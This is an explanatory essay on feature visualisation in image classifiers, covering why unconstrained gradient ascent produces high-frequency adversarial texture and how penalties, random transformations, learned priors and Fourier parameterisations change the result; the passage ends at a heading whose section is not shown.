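# Limiting resolution and colour to prevent adversarial texture in feature visualisation

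## What is feature visualisation, and what goes wrong without constraints?

Feature visualisation is a method for studying what a neural network responds to. A network that processes images takes in a grid of pixel values and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. A researcher picks one part of the network and has a computer gradually adjust an image until that part responds strongly. The resulting image is a clue to what that part has learned to detect. Without constraints, the procedure tends to produce noise, so researchers have spent years working out how to limit what the image may contain, such as how fine its detail may be or whether it may have colour.

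The chosen part is called the unit. It can be a single neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image), the score for one class or, in a model that predicts brain activity, the predicted response of one brain region. The unit's activation, f(x), is its numerical response to an image x. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) used images 227 pixels on a side with three colour values per pixel, so x was a list of about 155,000 numbers.

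Gradient ascent usually starts from random noise and repeats one step:

x ← x + η∇f(x)

Each entry of the gradient ∇f(x) is the rate at which the activation would rise if the corresponding number in x rose slightly. Backpropagation, which also supplies gradients during training, computes all the entries in one backward sweep through the network. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed and the image changes. The researcher chooses the step size η, a small number, by trial. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran 2,560 steps per image. The search is not guaranteed to end at the highest possible activation, because f has many local peaks and gradient ascent climbs whichever one lies uphill from the start.

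The choice of f also matters. For a class, Olah and colleagues got better pictures by maximising the raw score than by maximising the probability, which the network computes from the scores of all the classes. This may be because the easiest way to raise a probability is to lower the scores of the other classes. But Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that an image optimised for the raw "hartebeest" score is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike. A high activation therefore does not imply high selectivity, which is how much more an image activates its target than it activates other units.

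### Why make images when one could look for them?

An alternative to feature visualisation is to run many photographs through the network and keep those with the highest activations. But a photograph contains many things, so if a neuron responds to a lawn mower on grass, we can't tell from the photograph alone whether the mower or the grass matters. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) optimised an image for the lawn mower neuron and grass appeared in it, which is some evidence that the network had come to rely on the grass.

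In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues optimised images until a captioning network described them as a bird sitting on a branch. The images contained branches and trees but no bird. When they erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network still reported one. Optimisation had revealed that the branches caused the caption, while the bird only tends to accompany it.

Photographs can also correct the impression given by an optimised image. Olah and colleagues optimised an image for one unit and got eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When they optimised several images together and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. The photographs that activated the unit also fitted this reading, including one of a spoon with a furlike texture and colour. A single optimised image is one extreme example, and it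 can mislead even when it is easy to recognise what it shows.

### The failure

All of those pictures came from searches with some restriction on the image. Plain gradient ascent raises the activation as intended, but it also fills the image with fine patterns that mean nothing to a person. Olah and colleagues compare the result to an optical illusion for neural networks. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. They started from the average of those photographs, added a little noise, and followed the gradient until the network was 99.99% confident in the target class. The images were mostly unrecognisable. Adding a penalty made them more recognisable but slightly lowered the confidence.

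Spatial frequency measures how rapidly brightness or colour varies across an image, in cycles per image width. A sky that darkens gently from one side to the other has a very low frequency. In an image 256 pixels wide, columns that alternate between black and white reach 128 cycles, the highest frequency the grid can hold. Every sharp edge needs high frequencies, so they aren't always noise. Yosinski and colleagues list the "hacks" that raise activation in unrestricted searches as extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and copies of a motif scattered without overall structure. A limit on spatial frequency directly affects only the second.

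The fine patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly, usually too slightly to see, so that a network gives the wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. Szegedy and colleagues took a correctly classified image x and searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign x + r to a class they had chosen. With such changes, they made a network classify a varied set of photographs as ostriches, though the photographs looked the same as before.

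Feature visualisation runs much the same search from a different starting point. There is no original photograph, and so no correct answer to change, which means "adversarial" applies more loosely here. Adversarial texture means patterns that raise the activation without showing what the unit responds to in natural images. The network does compute a high value for the texture, which would matter to someone interested in attacks. The texture is a problem only for someone who wants to know what the unit does with ordinary pictures.

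The problem hardly showed at first. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method on handwritten digits and on patches of photographs 12 pixels square. It held the overall magnitude of the image fixed, and most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. On patches 20 pixels square, the search no longer settled on one pattern. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) made images for whole classes in a large image classifier, and Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples the same year. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) added a smoothness penalty. In 2015 Yosinski and colleagues blurred the image between steps, while Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka at Google shifted it randomly and worked at several scales. By 2016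 Mordvintsev was evening out the frequencies in the gradient, and Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had moved the search inside an image generator. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert put all this work into one framework in 2017.

### Four kinds of remedy

With a penalty, the search maximises f(x) − λR(x) instead of f(x), where R measures something undesirable and λ sets the penalty's strength. Mahendran and Vedaldi used total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for speckle and zero for flat regions. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) got fairly good images with total variation as the only restriction. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect, and Olah and colleagues note that it amounts to penalising each component of the image according to its frequency. Both methods penalise edges as well as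 noise.

Transformation robustness makes the test harder without restricting the image directly. At each step the computer randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before measuring the activation, so the search favours images that score well on average. A one-pixel shift swaps the black and white in a pattern of one-pixel stripes but barely alters a broad shape. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

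A learned image prior uses a second network to capture what pictures look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a generator G, which turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. The search adjusts h, rather than the pixels, to raise f(G(h)).

Changing the parameterisation also replaces the pixels with other numbers, but it uses a fixed mathematical rule, rather than a network trained on photographs, to convert them into an image. Olah and colleagues adjusted the strengths of waves of different spatial frequencies, scaled so that broad shapes change quickly and fine detail changes slowly.

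Researchers freely combine these methods. *SALVE* (2025) uses total variation, a penalty on large pixel values and a series of random transformations. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) optimises wave strengths under random shifts, rotations of up to 15 degrees and rescaling of up to 10%, and adds two penalties. When a combination produces a clean image, it is hard to tell which method was responsible.

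### Whose picture is it?

Learned priors give by far the most realistic results, but a generator trained on photographs can draw a convincing face with very little prompting. If a face appears, the unit may respond to faces or to something vaguer, such as a dark patch above a light one. In the second case, the generator may have added the face because photographed faces contain such patches. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, give this as their reason for not using a learned prior when they visualise a model of the brain's face area. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, call it impossible to separate the generator's contribution from the unit's.

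Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their generator did not force every image to look like a normal photograph. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and randomly reassembled for the first network, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator used for all three networks, units for ordinary classes produced ordinary objects, and units for altered classes produced cut-up, miscoloured or washed-out ones.

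However, the test has limits. The generator had learned to turn one network's internal features back into images, and all three tested networks shared that network's architecture. Picture quality fell when the architecture was less similar. The test also involved units with strong, deliberately trained preferences, which leaves open how much a generator adds when the preference is weak or odd. For hidden units, the generator drew the faces of people and animals poorly, so the prior may also cause things to be missing from a picture.

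Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) do not conclude that weaker constraints are better. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that people can read an explanation only if it stays close to natural images. They seek the image distribution closest to that of natural images, subject to its average activation reaching a set level. The solution multiplies the probability of each natural image x by exp(βf(x)), where f(x) is the activation and β sets how strongly it is weighted, and then rescales. This is a principled way to trade activation against naturalness, but in practice a diffusion model (a generator that makes pictures out of noise) has to stand in for the natural distribution. It is then unclear again whether what the picture shows comes from the network being studied or from the diffusion model.

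A limit on fine detail contains no information about faces, so it cannot add a face to the image. It does introduce a bias, because it hides the preference of a unit that responds to fine stripes, but that bias is easy to state in advance.

### Costly, slow or impossible

The literature often blurs the differences between methods for suppressing texture. A penalty gives some images a worse score on the objective. Preconditioning rescales the optimiser's steps so that it moves faster in some directions than in others, which makes some images slower to reach. A hard constraint prevents the optimiser from producing some images at all.

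As a toy example, suppose an image had only two adjustable numbers, a for coarse shape and b for fine texture, each between 0 and 1. Let f = a + 3b, so increasing b raises f three times as much as increasing a by the same amount. Both start at 0, and the step size η is 0.01. The penalty subtracts 5b² from f. With preconditioning, the optimiser adjusts z instead of b, where b = 0.1z. The factor of 0.1 applies once in the gradient and again when z is converted to b, so b grows a hundred times more slowly than if the optimiser adjusted it directly. The hard constraint fixes b at 0.

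| Method | b after 100 steps | b in the long run | Activation in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Penalty | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Preconditioning | 0.03 | 1 | 4 |
| Hard constraint | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The preconditioned image is clean only if the researcher stops early. After 100 steps it looks almost as clean as the constrained image, but after about 3,300 steps it is identical to the image with no protection.

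Real activations have many local peaks, so preconditioning can also change which peak the search climbs. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their Fourier method did this or only sped up the search. The activation kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that the search had not finished. But with every other safeguard off, the method did seem to reduce high-frequency patterns.

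Fel and colleagues later found that the Fourier method did not reduce high frequencies enough for a vision transformer, a more recent type of network. They used the method to make ten images for each of 1,000 classes, and these had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. As a hard constraint, they fix the strength of every wave at its average over natural images and let the optimiser adjust only the phases, which determine where the peaks of each wave fall. The images still contain fine waves, but these can't grow stronger than in a typical photograph.

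Even so, the same paper's introduction describes the earlier Fourier method as a way to penalise high frequencies. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) is even less accurate, stating that optimising in the frequency domain "inherently suppresses" high-frequency artefacts. Its formula weights all frequencies equally and can represent any image that pixels can.

Capping an image's resolution and removing its colour are both hard constraints. A schedule that starts coarse and allows detail later is a hard constraint only during the coarse stage. After that, the optimiser can produce fine patterns again, and if it still doesn't, that is because the coarse stage left it near a different local maximum.

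## Why do unconstrained images fill with fine texture?

There are three main explanations for the fine texture. Backpropagation itself may put high frequencies into the gradient, regardless of what the network has learned. An image can also vary in many more fine ways than coarse ones, so an unguided search mostly makes fine changes. And networks may have learned to use fine patterns that help them classify photographs but that a tiny change can create or destroy. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues suspected that the layers that shrink the image were responsible, but wrote that they did not fully understand the cause. All three explanations could be true, but they imply that different constraints should work.

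### High frequencies in the gradient

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. At each stop it multiplies the pixels underneath by the weights and adds up the results. The stride is the distance between stops. With a stride of 2, the output is half as wide as the input, and many networks shrink the image this way from layer to layer.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a small example of what this does to the gradient. The image is 16 pixels square and every pixel equals 1. The kernel covers 2×2 pixels, with weights 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. The stride is 2, so each pixel meets exactly one weight. Let f be the sum of the 64 outputs. Each output is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so f = 128. The gradient at each pixel is simply the weight which that pixel meets, and its top left corner looks like this:

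```
1   1   1   1
1  −1   1  −1
1   1   1   1
1  −1   1  −1
```

The pattern repeats every two pixels, or eight times across the image, which is the highest frequency a 16-pixel grid can represent. The gradient is the same for any starting image because the layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. With a stride of 1, all four weights would apply to every pixel away from the border, so the gradient would be 2 at each of those pixels.

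This tiny network does respond more to the checkered image than to a uniformly brighter one, so the pattern isn't an error in the gradient. One step of gradient ascent with η = 0.1 raises three pixels in each block to 1.1 and lowers the fourth to 0.9, which increases f from 128 to 153.6. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 changes each pixel by just as much, but only raises f to 140.8.

Larger kernels add a second source of unevenness. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, point out that when the stride doesn't divide the kernel's width, some pixels are multiplied by more weights than others. With a width of 3 and a stride of 2, the difference is a factor of two along a line and four in two dimensions. A kernel one pixel wide with a stride of 2 skips three quarters of the pixels, so they receive no gradient through that layer. The widely used networks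 ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain such layers. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, used gradient descent to reconstruct a photograph from the activations of an untrained ResNet-34, and the skipped pixels introduced noise. They compared this with a version that shrinks the image by smooth interpolation instead. Neither network was trained, so learned features cannot explain the difference.

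Networks also shrink images by pooling, which replaces each small block with one number. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in the block. During backpropagation, the pixel that held this value receives the whole gradient, whereas average pooling divides the gradient equally among the block's pixels. The position of the largest value varies from block to block, so max-pooling should produce irregular speckle rather than the regular grid produced by a strided convolution. Odena and colleagues saw both kinds of pattern in unconstrained images and attributed the less organised kind to max-pooling.

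Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the effect layer by layer. They followed the gradient backwards through a ResNet-50, computed its strength at each spatial frequency, and fitted a straight line. A steep downward slope means the gradient has little fine detail. The slope became abruptly flatter at each max-pooling layer and stayed roughly stable between these layers. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend. Average pooling reduced the high frequencies, although some remained.

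According to their appendix, the altered ResNet also used average pooling in place of its strided convolutions, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of max-pooling. Their VGG16 results are easier to interpret because that network shrinks the image only by pooling. Average pooling helped there too, as did max-pooling with a stride of 1. Increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little further difference.

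Muzellec and colleagues then asked whether the fine part of the gradient carries information. For a small change ε to an image x, calculus gives the approximation

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x)

They removed high frequencies from the gradient and measured how much worse this prediction became. Even with very heavy filtering, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient. It was much larger when they replaced the gradient with zeros, noise or a shuffled copy. They concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative and can be treated as noise.

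That conclusion is too strong for feature visualisation. The formula multiplies the gradient by the change in the image, so it only tests the parts of the gradient that the change contains. If h is the fine part of the gradient, a change that has little in common with h will barely reveal it, but adding th to the image, for small t, raises the activation by about t‖h‖². Gradient ascent always includes that step. The fine part may therefore barely affect how the activation responds to most changes to an image, yet still dominate the change that the optimiser makes.

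The filtering does help with a different task, computing saliency maps. These show how much each pixel of a given photograph matters to the network's output, and many methods compute them from the gradient. Muzellec and colleagues' method, FORGrad, removes frequencies above a cut-off chosen separately for each network and type of map. They scored maps by faithfulness, which is high if the network's confidence rises quickly as the top-ranked pixels appear and falls quickly as they disappear. On ResNet-50, filtering raised the score from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plainest kind of map, and from 0.23 to 0.37 for a method that averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the photograph. The score hardly changed (from 0.36 to 0.35) for a method that takes the variance of those gradients instead. So the coarse part of the gradient is a better guide to which regions matter in a real photograph.

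There is also some evidence that trained networks depend on the pixels that their strides favour. In 2024 Herdt and colleagues replaced nearly all the strided convolutions in a trained ResNet-50 with smoother substitutes, which they trained to copy the originals' outputs. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, and the saliency maps became less noisy. But across their ImageNet networks, the new maps were on average 11.8% worse at picking out pixels whose deletion hurts the network's performance. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original networks rely on fewer pixels because the stride makes some pixels count more.

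### More fine directions than coarse ones

Even if a network had no strides or pooling, its input images would have many more ways to vary in fine detail than in coarse structure. A 256×256 grayscale image can be written as a sum of waves with 65,536 coefficients, as many as it has pixels. Only 4,096 of these, or one sixteenth, belong to waves with up to about 32 cycles per image width in each direction. The other fifteen sixteenths describe finer detail.

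If the gradient spreads evenly over all the coefficients, fifteen sixteenths of the squared size of each step goes into detail finer than the central block. The random noise from which the search usually starts has the same mix of coarse and fine detail. For a small step of fixed size, the largest possible rise in activation is proportional to the length of the gradient along the directions the search may use. The central block contains one sixteenth of the squared length, and therefore a quarter of the length, so a search confined to coarse waves would at first gain activation only a quarter as fast as an unrestricted one. This happens because there are so many fine waves, even if no single one is especially effective.

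Real gradients aren't spread evenly across frequencies, and the amount of fine detail depends on the network. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) found that the share of the gradient at high frequencies was about 0.48 for networks with standard training and about 0.28 for networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Among the standard networks, it was 0.55 for a ResNet-50 and 0.37 for a vision transformer. The number of fine and coarse waves depends only on the image grid, so it can't account for these differences, but it does explain why a fairly weak response to each fine wave can add up to an image full of texture.

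*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) suggests that the balance between coarse and fine directions matters a great deal. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wrote the change to an image as a sum of changes at several resolutions and optimised them all together. The resulting changes looked interpretable to people rather than like noise, even with ordinary pretrained networks. The sum still included full resolution, so the optimiser could have produced the same noise as before.

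The 2×2 kernel shows why it might not. If each block has one extra number that brightens all four of its pixels, the gradient for that number is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. A step with η = 0.1 then adds 0.2 to every pixel through the shared number, while the pixels' own changes add or subtract 0.1. Every pixel becomes brighter, and the checkerboard remains as a smaller variation in brightness.

### Patterns that are predictive but fragile

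A network may also respond to fine patterns because they help it classify images. Suppose photographs of one class contain a faint, fine pattern of strength 0.01 and other photographs don't. A network that multiplies this strength by 100 can use the pattern as a reliable clue to the class. But someone who can alter an image by 0.01 can erase the pattern, or add it to any photograph, without anyone noticing. Gradient ascent would build up the pattern 100 times faster than a shape with a weight of 1, so the texture in the image would come from what the network learned from the data.

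Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on such clues. Ordinary training chooses weights θ that minimise the average error L on labelled images (x, y). Adversarial training instead solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over small δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

At each step of adversarial training, the computer searches for the small change δ to the image that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the right answer. According to the literature review in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026), for one choice of error measure this is equivalent to penalising how much the network's output varies between nearby images. The procedure does not explicitly involve spatial frequency.

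If the texture comes from fragile clues, images made from an adversarially trained network should look cleaner without any constraint on the image. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that they do in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They trained ResNet-50 networks with and without adversarial training, then maximised the activation of units in the layer just before the output, using no penalty, blurring or random shifts. With the standard network, the activation rose, but the images looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image. The adversarially trained network produced recognisable features, such as stripes or red limbs. The same unit produced the same feature from different starting images, and the test photographs that most activated the unit also contained that feature.

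Both networks had the same strides and pooling layers, and both searches ran on the same image grid. Only the weights differed. This is strong evidence that neither downsampling nor the number of fine directions is enough to produce the texture.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) extended the result to CLIP, a much more general model that learned to match pictures with captions. They took CLIP's trained image encoder, which describes a picture as a list of numbers, and trained it further to give a slightly altered photograph the same description that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. No pixel could change by more than 4 of 255 brightness levels. They then started from a noisy grey image and adjusted it until its description matched that of a chosen photograph.

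The result was noise with the original encoder, but with the retrained one the image approximated the photograph's subject, colours and layout, down to small details such as text. This differs from feature visualisation in that the target is a whole description rather than one unit, but it uses the same kind of unconstrained search. The retraining left the encoder's layers in place, including the strided convolutions that shrink its input.

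*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares the gradients of robust and non-robust networks across several architectures. The non-robust networks have noise-like gradients, while the robust ones have much smaller gradients that concentrate on the edges in the photograph. Some of the robust networks became robust through a penalty on gradient size, without training on adversarial examples, which suggests that the network's sensitivity to small changes is what matters.

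The likeliest way to reconcile this with the noisy gradients of an untrained ResNet is that strides and pooling produce high frequencies by default, and ordinary training puts little pressure on the network to cancel them. Odena and colleagues note that a network could in principle learn weights that balance out an uneven stride, but that this is difficult in practice. Adversarial training adds that pressure, because a network that is highly sensitive to a checkerboard is easy to attack.

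On that reading, adversarial training would clean up the images whether the fine patterns were useful clues or accidents of the architecture, because it suppresses sensitivity to both. The cleaner images therefore don't by themselves support the fragile-clue explanation. We also need evidence that the patterns help with ordinary photographs.

Accuracy offers some evidence that adversarial training removes useful clues. The standard ResNet-50 that Herdt and colleagues used in 2024 reached 76.15% on ImageNet, while their adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 57.89%. Part of this 18-point loss may instead come from adversarial training being a harder task. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) argues that fragile clues are useful in medical images too. It also uses adversarial training to make networks ignore these clues, in order to measure how well the networks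 do with what remains.

Attacks that work on several networks provide another test. A pattern that exploits the exact grid of one network's strides shouldn't have much effect on a network with a different design, but a clue in the data might fool both. Jiang and Chen used a standard ResNet-50 to make small adversarial changes to photographs, then tested four networks of other designs on them, including two kinds of transformer. These networks misclassified 44.0% of the images on average, though this includes photographs they would have misclassified anyway. When Jiang and Chen made the changes with an adversarially trained network, the figure was 76.0%. So other networks share some of what the standard network responds to, but much of it seems specific to that network. I expect an unconstrained visualisation to contain a similar mixture.

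Adversarial training also doesn't remove every misleading pattern. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) finds that adversarial examples made from robust networks contain less high-frequency content than those made from standard networks, but still more than natural images. It also finds that the damage to robust networks comes from low and middle frequencies.

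### Networks without pooling

Max-pooling can't be responsible for two patterns found with vision transformers, which have no max-pooling layers. Fel and colleagues found that visualisations of one vision transformer contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* reports a related pattern. It uses activation maximisation to make small changes to photographs so that a vision transformer assigns the photographs to a chosen class. The changes form a visible grid or checkerboard, despite a total variation penalty.

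Vision transformers also downsample, in a broad sense, and this might contribute to the texture. A vision transformer begins by cutting the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and applies the same weights to each. This is a convolution whose stride equals the width of its kernel. Each pixel is multiplied only by the weights for its position in the patch, so the gradient can carry a pattern that repeats from patch to patch. In Croce and colleagues' experiments, images made from a robust (adversarially trained) vision transformer had recognisable content but often showed square patches, which they attribute to this first step. Images made from the robust convolutional encoders had no such squares.

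Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering the gradient helped their vision transformer less than their convolutional networks, and they suspect a different mechanism is at work in transformers. Cutting an image into patches explains why a pattern might repeat every 16 pixels, but not the fine texture inside a patch, which depends on the network's learned weights.

### What each explanation predicts about constraints

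If strides and pooling cause the texture, then moving the image relative to the network's grid should remove much of it. In the 2×2 example, averaging the gradient over four positions, with the image shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction, gives every pixel (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the checkerboard cancels exactly. Odena and colleagues saw a partial version of this effect in DeepDream, a Google program that exaggerates the patterns a network finds in an image. Its images had severe artefacts when the network stayed in a fixed position and fewer when the position changed at every step.

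Shifting the image by one or two pixels should be less effective against patterns that come from deeper layers. A network that halves its resolution five times can produce patterns that repeat every 32 pixels, which such a small shift hardly disturbs. Limiting fine detail could also leave these patterns in place, because they repeat only eight times across the width of a 256-pixel image.

If the problem is the number of fine directions, slowing or forbidding fine changes should help with any network, whatever its layers. Removing colour should work differently, because it reduces each pixel from three numbers to one but leaves the proportion of fine to coarse waves unchanged. If the gradient also spreads evenly over the colour channels, activation should initially rise at 1/√3 (about 58%) of its former rate, without the image becoming any smoother.

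If the fragile-clue explanation is right, random shifts should leave a good deal of texture behind, because a convolutional network can recognise a texture almost anywhere in the image. Engstrom and colleagues' comparison fits this. Random shifts and rotations improved the images they made from a standard VGG16, but these were still much harder to recognise than the unconstrained images from the robust ResNet-50. The two networks differ in design, so the comparison is only suggestive.

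A hard limit on spatial frequency should remove a fragile clue if the clue is finer than the limit allows. But the unit may use that clue on ordinary photographs, and then the cleaner picture leaves out part of what the unit responds to. Adversarial training needs no limit on the image, but it changes the weights, so the resulting pictures describe a different network from the one the researcher set out to study.

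## How does optimising Fourier coefficients instead of pixels change the result?

Optimising Fourier coefficients instead of pixels changes the result through the weight given to each wave and the choice of optimiser. Switching to waves does not by itself change the path gradient ascent takes. Some methods also exclude certain waves or fix their strength.

The Fourier transform F turns an image x into a list of coefficients c, one for each wave. A coefficient is a complex number that records the wave's magnitude, which is how strong it is, and its phase, which sets where its peaks fall. The inverse transform F⁻¹ adds the waves together to recover the image. The usual Fourier method writes the image as

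x = F⁻¹(w·z)

The image's Fourier coefficients are c = w·z. The optimiser adjusts z, while the weights w are fixed, positive and smaller for finer waves. Because no weight is zero, the method can still produce any image that pixels can.

### How far each wave moves

Let k be a wave's spatial frequency in cycles per image width, and let g be the rate at which the activation f rises as the wave's coefficient c rises. Since c = w·z, the chain rule gives

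∂f/∂z = w·g

A plain gradient step therefore changes z by η·w·g. Multiplying by w again converts this into the change in the image:

Δc = w·Δz = η·w²·g

The weight is applied twice, as the factor of 0.1 was in the earlier toy example. With the common choice w = 1/k, a wave of 32 cycles therefore changes 1/1,024 as much as a wave of one cycle, if the activation is equally sensitive to both.

The result is different with the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. While the gradients keep a steady direction, every parameter moves by about η per step, whatever the size of its gradient. The weight in the gradient w·g cancels and only the weight that converts z into c remains, so the wave of 32 cycles moves about 1/32 as far as the wave of one cycle.

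The gap between 1/32 and 1/1,024 matters because an image has many fine waves. The table below assumes a 256×256 grayscale image and equal sensitivity to every wave. The last column gives the share of a step's squared size that goes into waves with more than 32 cycles.

| Optimiser and weights | Movement at 32 cycles, relative to 1 cycle | Share of the step above 32 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, w = 1 | 1 | 94% |
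| Adam, w = 1 | 1 | 94% |
| Adam, w = 1/k | 1/32 | 25% |
| Plain gradient, w = 1/k | 1/1,024 | 0.03% |

With Adam and w = 1/k, each doubling of frequency receives roughly the same share of the step. Photographs have roughly this balance too, so the search no longer obscures coarse shapes with fine detail, though it still adds plenty of detail.

In practice, some waves have larger gradients than others. Under plain gradient ascent, a large enough gradient can make up for a fine wave's small weight. Adam moves a fine wave by about the same amount whether its gradient is large or tiny. Relative to the one-cycle wave, Adam moves the 32-cycle wave further than plain gradient ascent would, unless the 32-cycle wave's gradient is more than 32 times as large as the one-cycle wave's.

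The weights also affect the starting image. If z starts as random noise with the same strength at every frequency, then the fine waves in c = w·z start out weak, so the image looks like soft clouds rather than static.

### Fourier coefficients without the weights

Suppose that w = 1 for every wave and that F is orthonormal, which means that it preserves lengths and angles. The gradient with respect to z is then just the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the pixels. A plain gradient step changes the image by

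Δx = F⁻¹(η·F(∇f)) = η·∇f

This is the same step that optimising the pixels directly would give, so from the same starting image, the two searches produce the same picture after every step.

For example, an image with two pixels has two "waves", the sum of the pixels and their difference, each divided by √2. Suppose the gradient is 3 for the left pixel and 1 for the right, and η = 0.1.

| Parameters and optimiser | Change in left pixel | Change in right pixel |
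|---|---|---|
| Pixels, plain gradient | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Waves, plain gradient | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Waves, plain gradient, weight of 0.5 on the difference | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| Pixels, Adam | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Waves, Adam | 0.14 | 0 |

Halving the weight of the fine wave makes the step more even, as intended. Adam gives different results for pixels and waves because it equalises the sizes of the updates to whatever numbers it adjusts. But switching from pixels to waves without weights doesn't necessarily improve the result, and in this example it makes the two pixels less alike than using Adam on pixels would.

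*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) states that the frequency domain "inherently suppresses" fine artefacts, but its algorithm would produce the same pictures if it optimised pixels with the same start and the same random transformations. This is because it takes 1,000 plain gradient steps and doesn't weight the Fourier coefficients. The transformations, which shift, rescale or rotate the image at each step, don't change this because they are applied after the image has been computed from the coefficients.

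The paper shows recognisable pictures, such as red and black spots for the ladybird class of a small convolutional network. If its code follows the algorithm, the random transformations make them recognisable. Plain gradient ascent without weights follows the same path in Fourier coefficients as in pixels, contrary to the paper's suggestion that its formula may change which local peak the search climbs.

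### The 2017 recipe

*Feature Visualization* used weights to scale the frequencies "so that they all have equal energy". In photographs, the typical magnitude of a wave falls roughly as 1/k, so dividing by k gives z about the same typical size at every frequency. Olah and colleagues also separated the colour channels, which tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

Fourier coefficients were meant to give the optimiser numbers that vary independently. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so changing the brightness of a whole region means changing thousands of pixels together. Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated as long as the relationship between neighbouring pixels is the same everywhere in the image, and changing a single coefficient can brighten half the image.

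The researchers used Adam with a step size of 0.05. To prevent artefacts at the edges, they padded the image by 16 pixels before the random shifts, scaling and rotation, and cropped off the padding afterwards.

The shifts complement the weights because they cancel many of the fine patterns tied to the network's grid but barely disturb broad shapes. Olah and colleagues got better images by combining the two methods than by using either alone.

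They also compared the directions in which the activation rises fastest under different measures of distance. If distance is the largest change to any single pixel, the best step moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down. This step increased high frequencies, whereas the weighted Fourier coordinates reduced them. Adam's first step on pixels has the same form, because it moves a pixel with a gradient of 0.01 as far as one with a gradient of 1. Using Adam can therefore make the pixel baseline noisier and the benefit of Fourier weights seem larger.

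*Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025), which studies networks that send different parts of an image through different modules, gives a later version of the recipe as an explicit formula:

x = sigmoid[F⁻¹(W·A·θ)], with W = 1/max(ωx, ωy, 1/224)

Here θ holds the numbers that the optimiser adjusts, A mixes the colours, and ωx and ωy are the horizontal and vertical frequencies in cycles per pixel. The images are 224 pixels wide, so the floor of 1/224 is one cycle per image. The floor prevents division by zero for the zero-frequency wave, which sets the overall brightness. The weights run from 224 for the coarsest waves to 2 for the finest, so Adam moves the finest waves about 1/112 as far as the coarsest.

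The paper correctly describes a smaller weight as a lower effective learning rate. But it also uses random shifts, rotations, rescaling and colour changes, along with noise that fades over 2,048 steps and a smoothness penalty. So we can't tell from its clean images how much the weights contribute.

### A faster route or a different destination?

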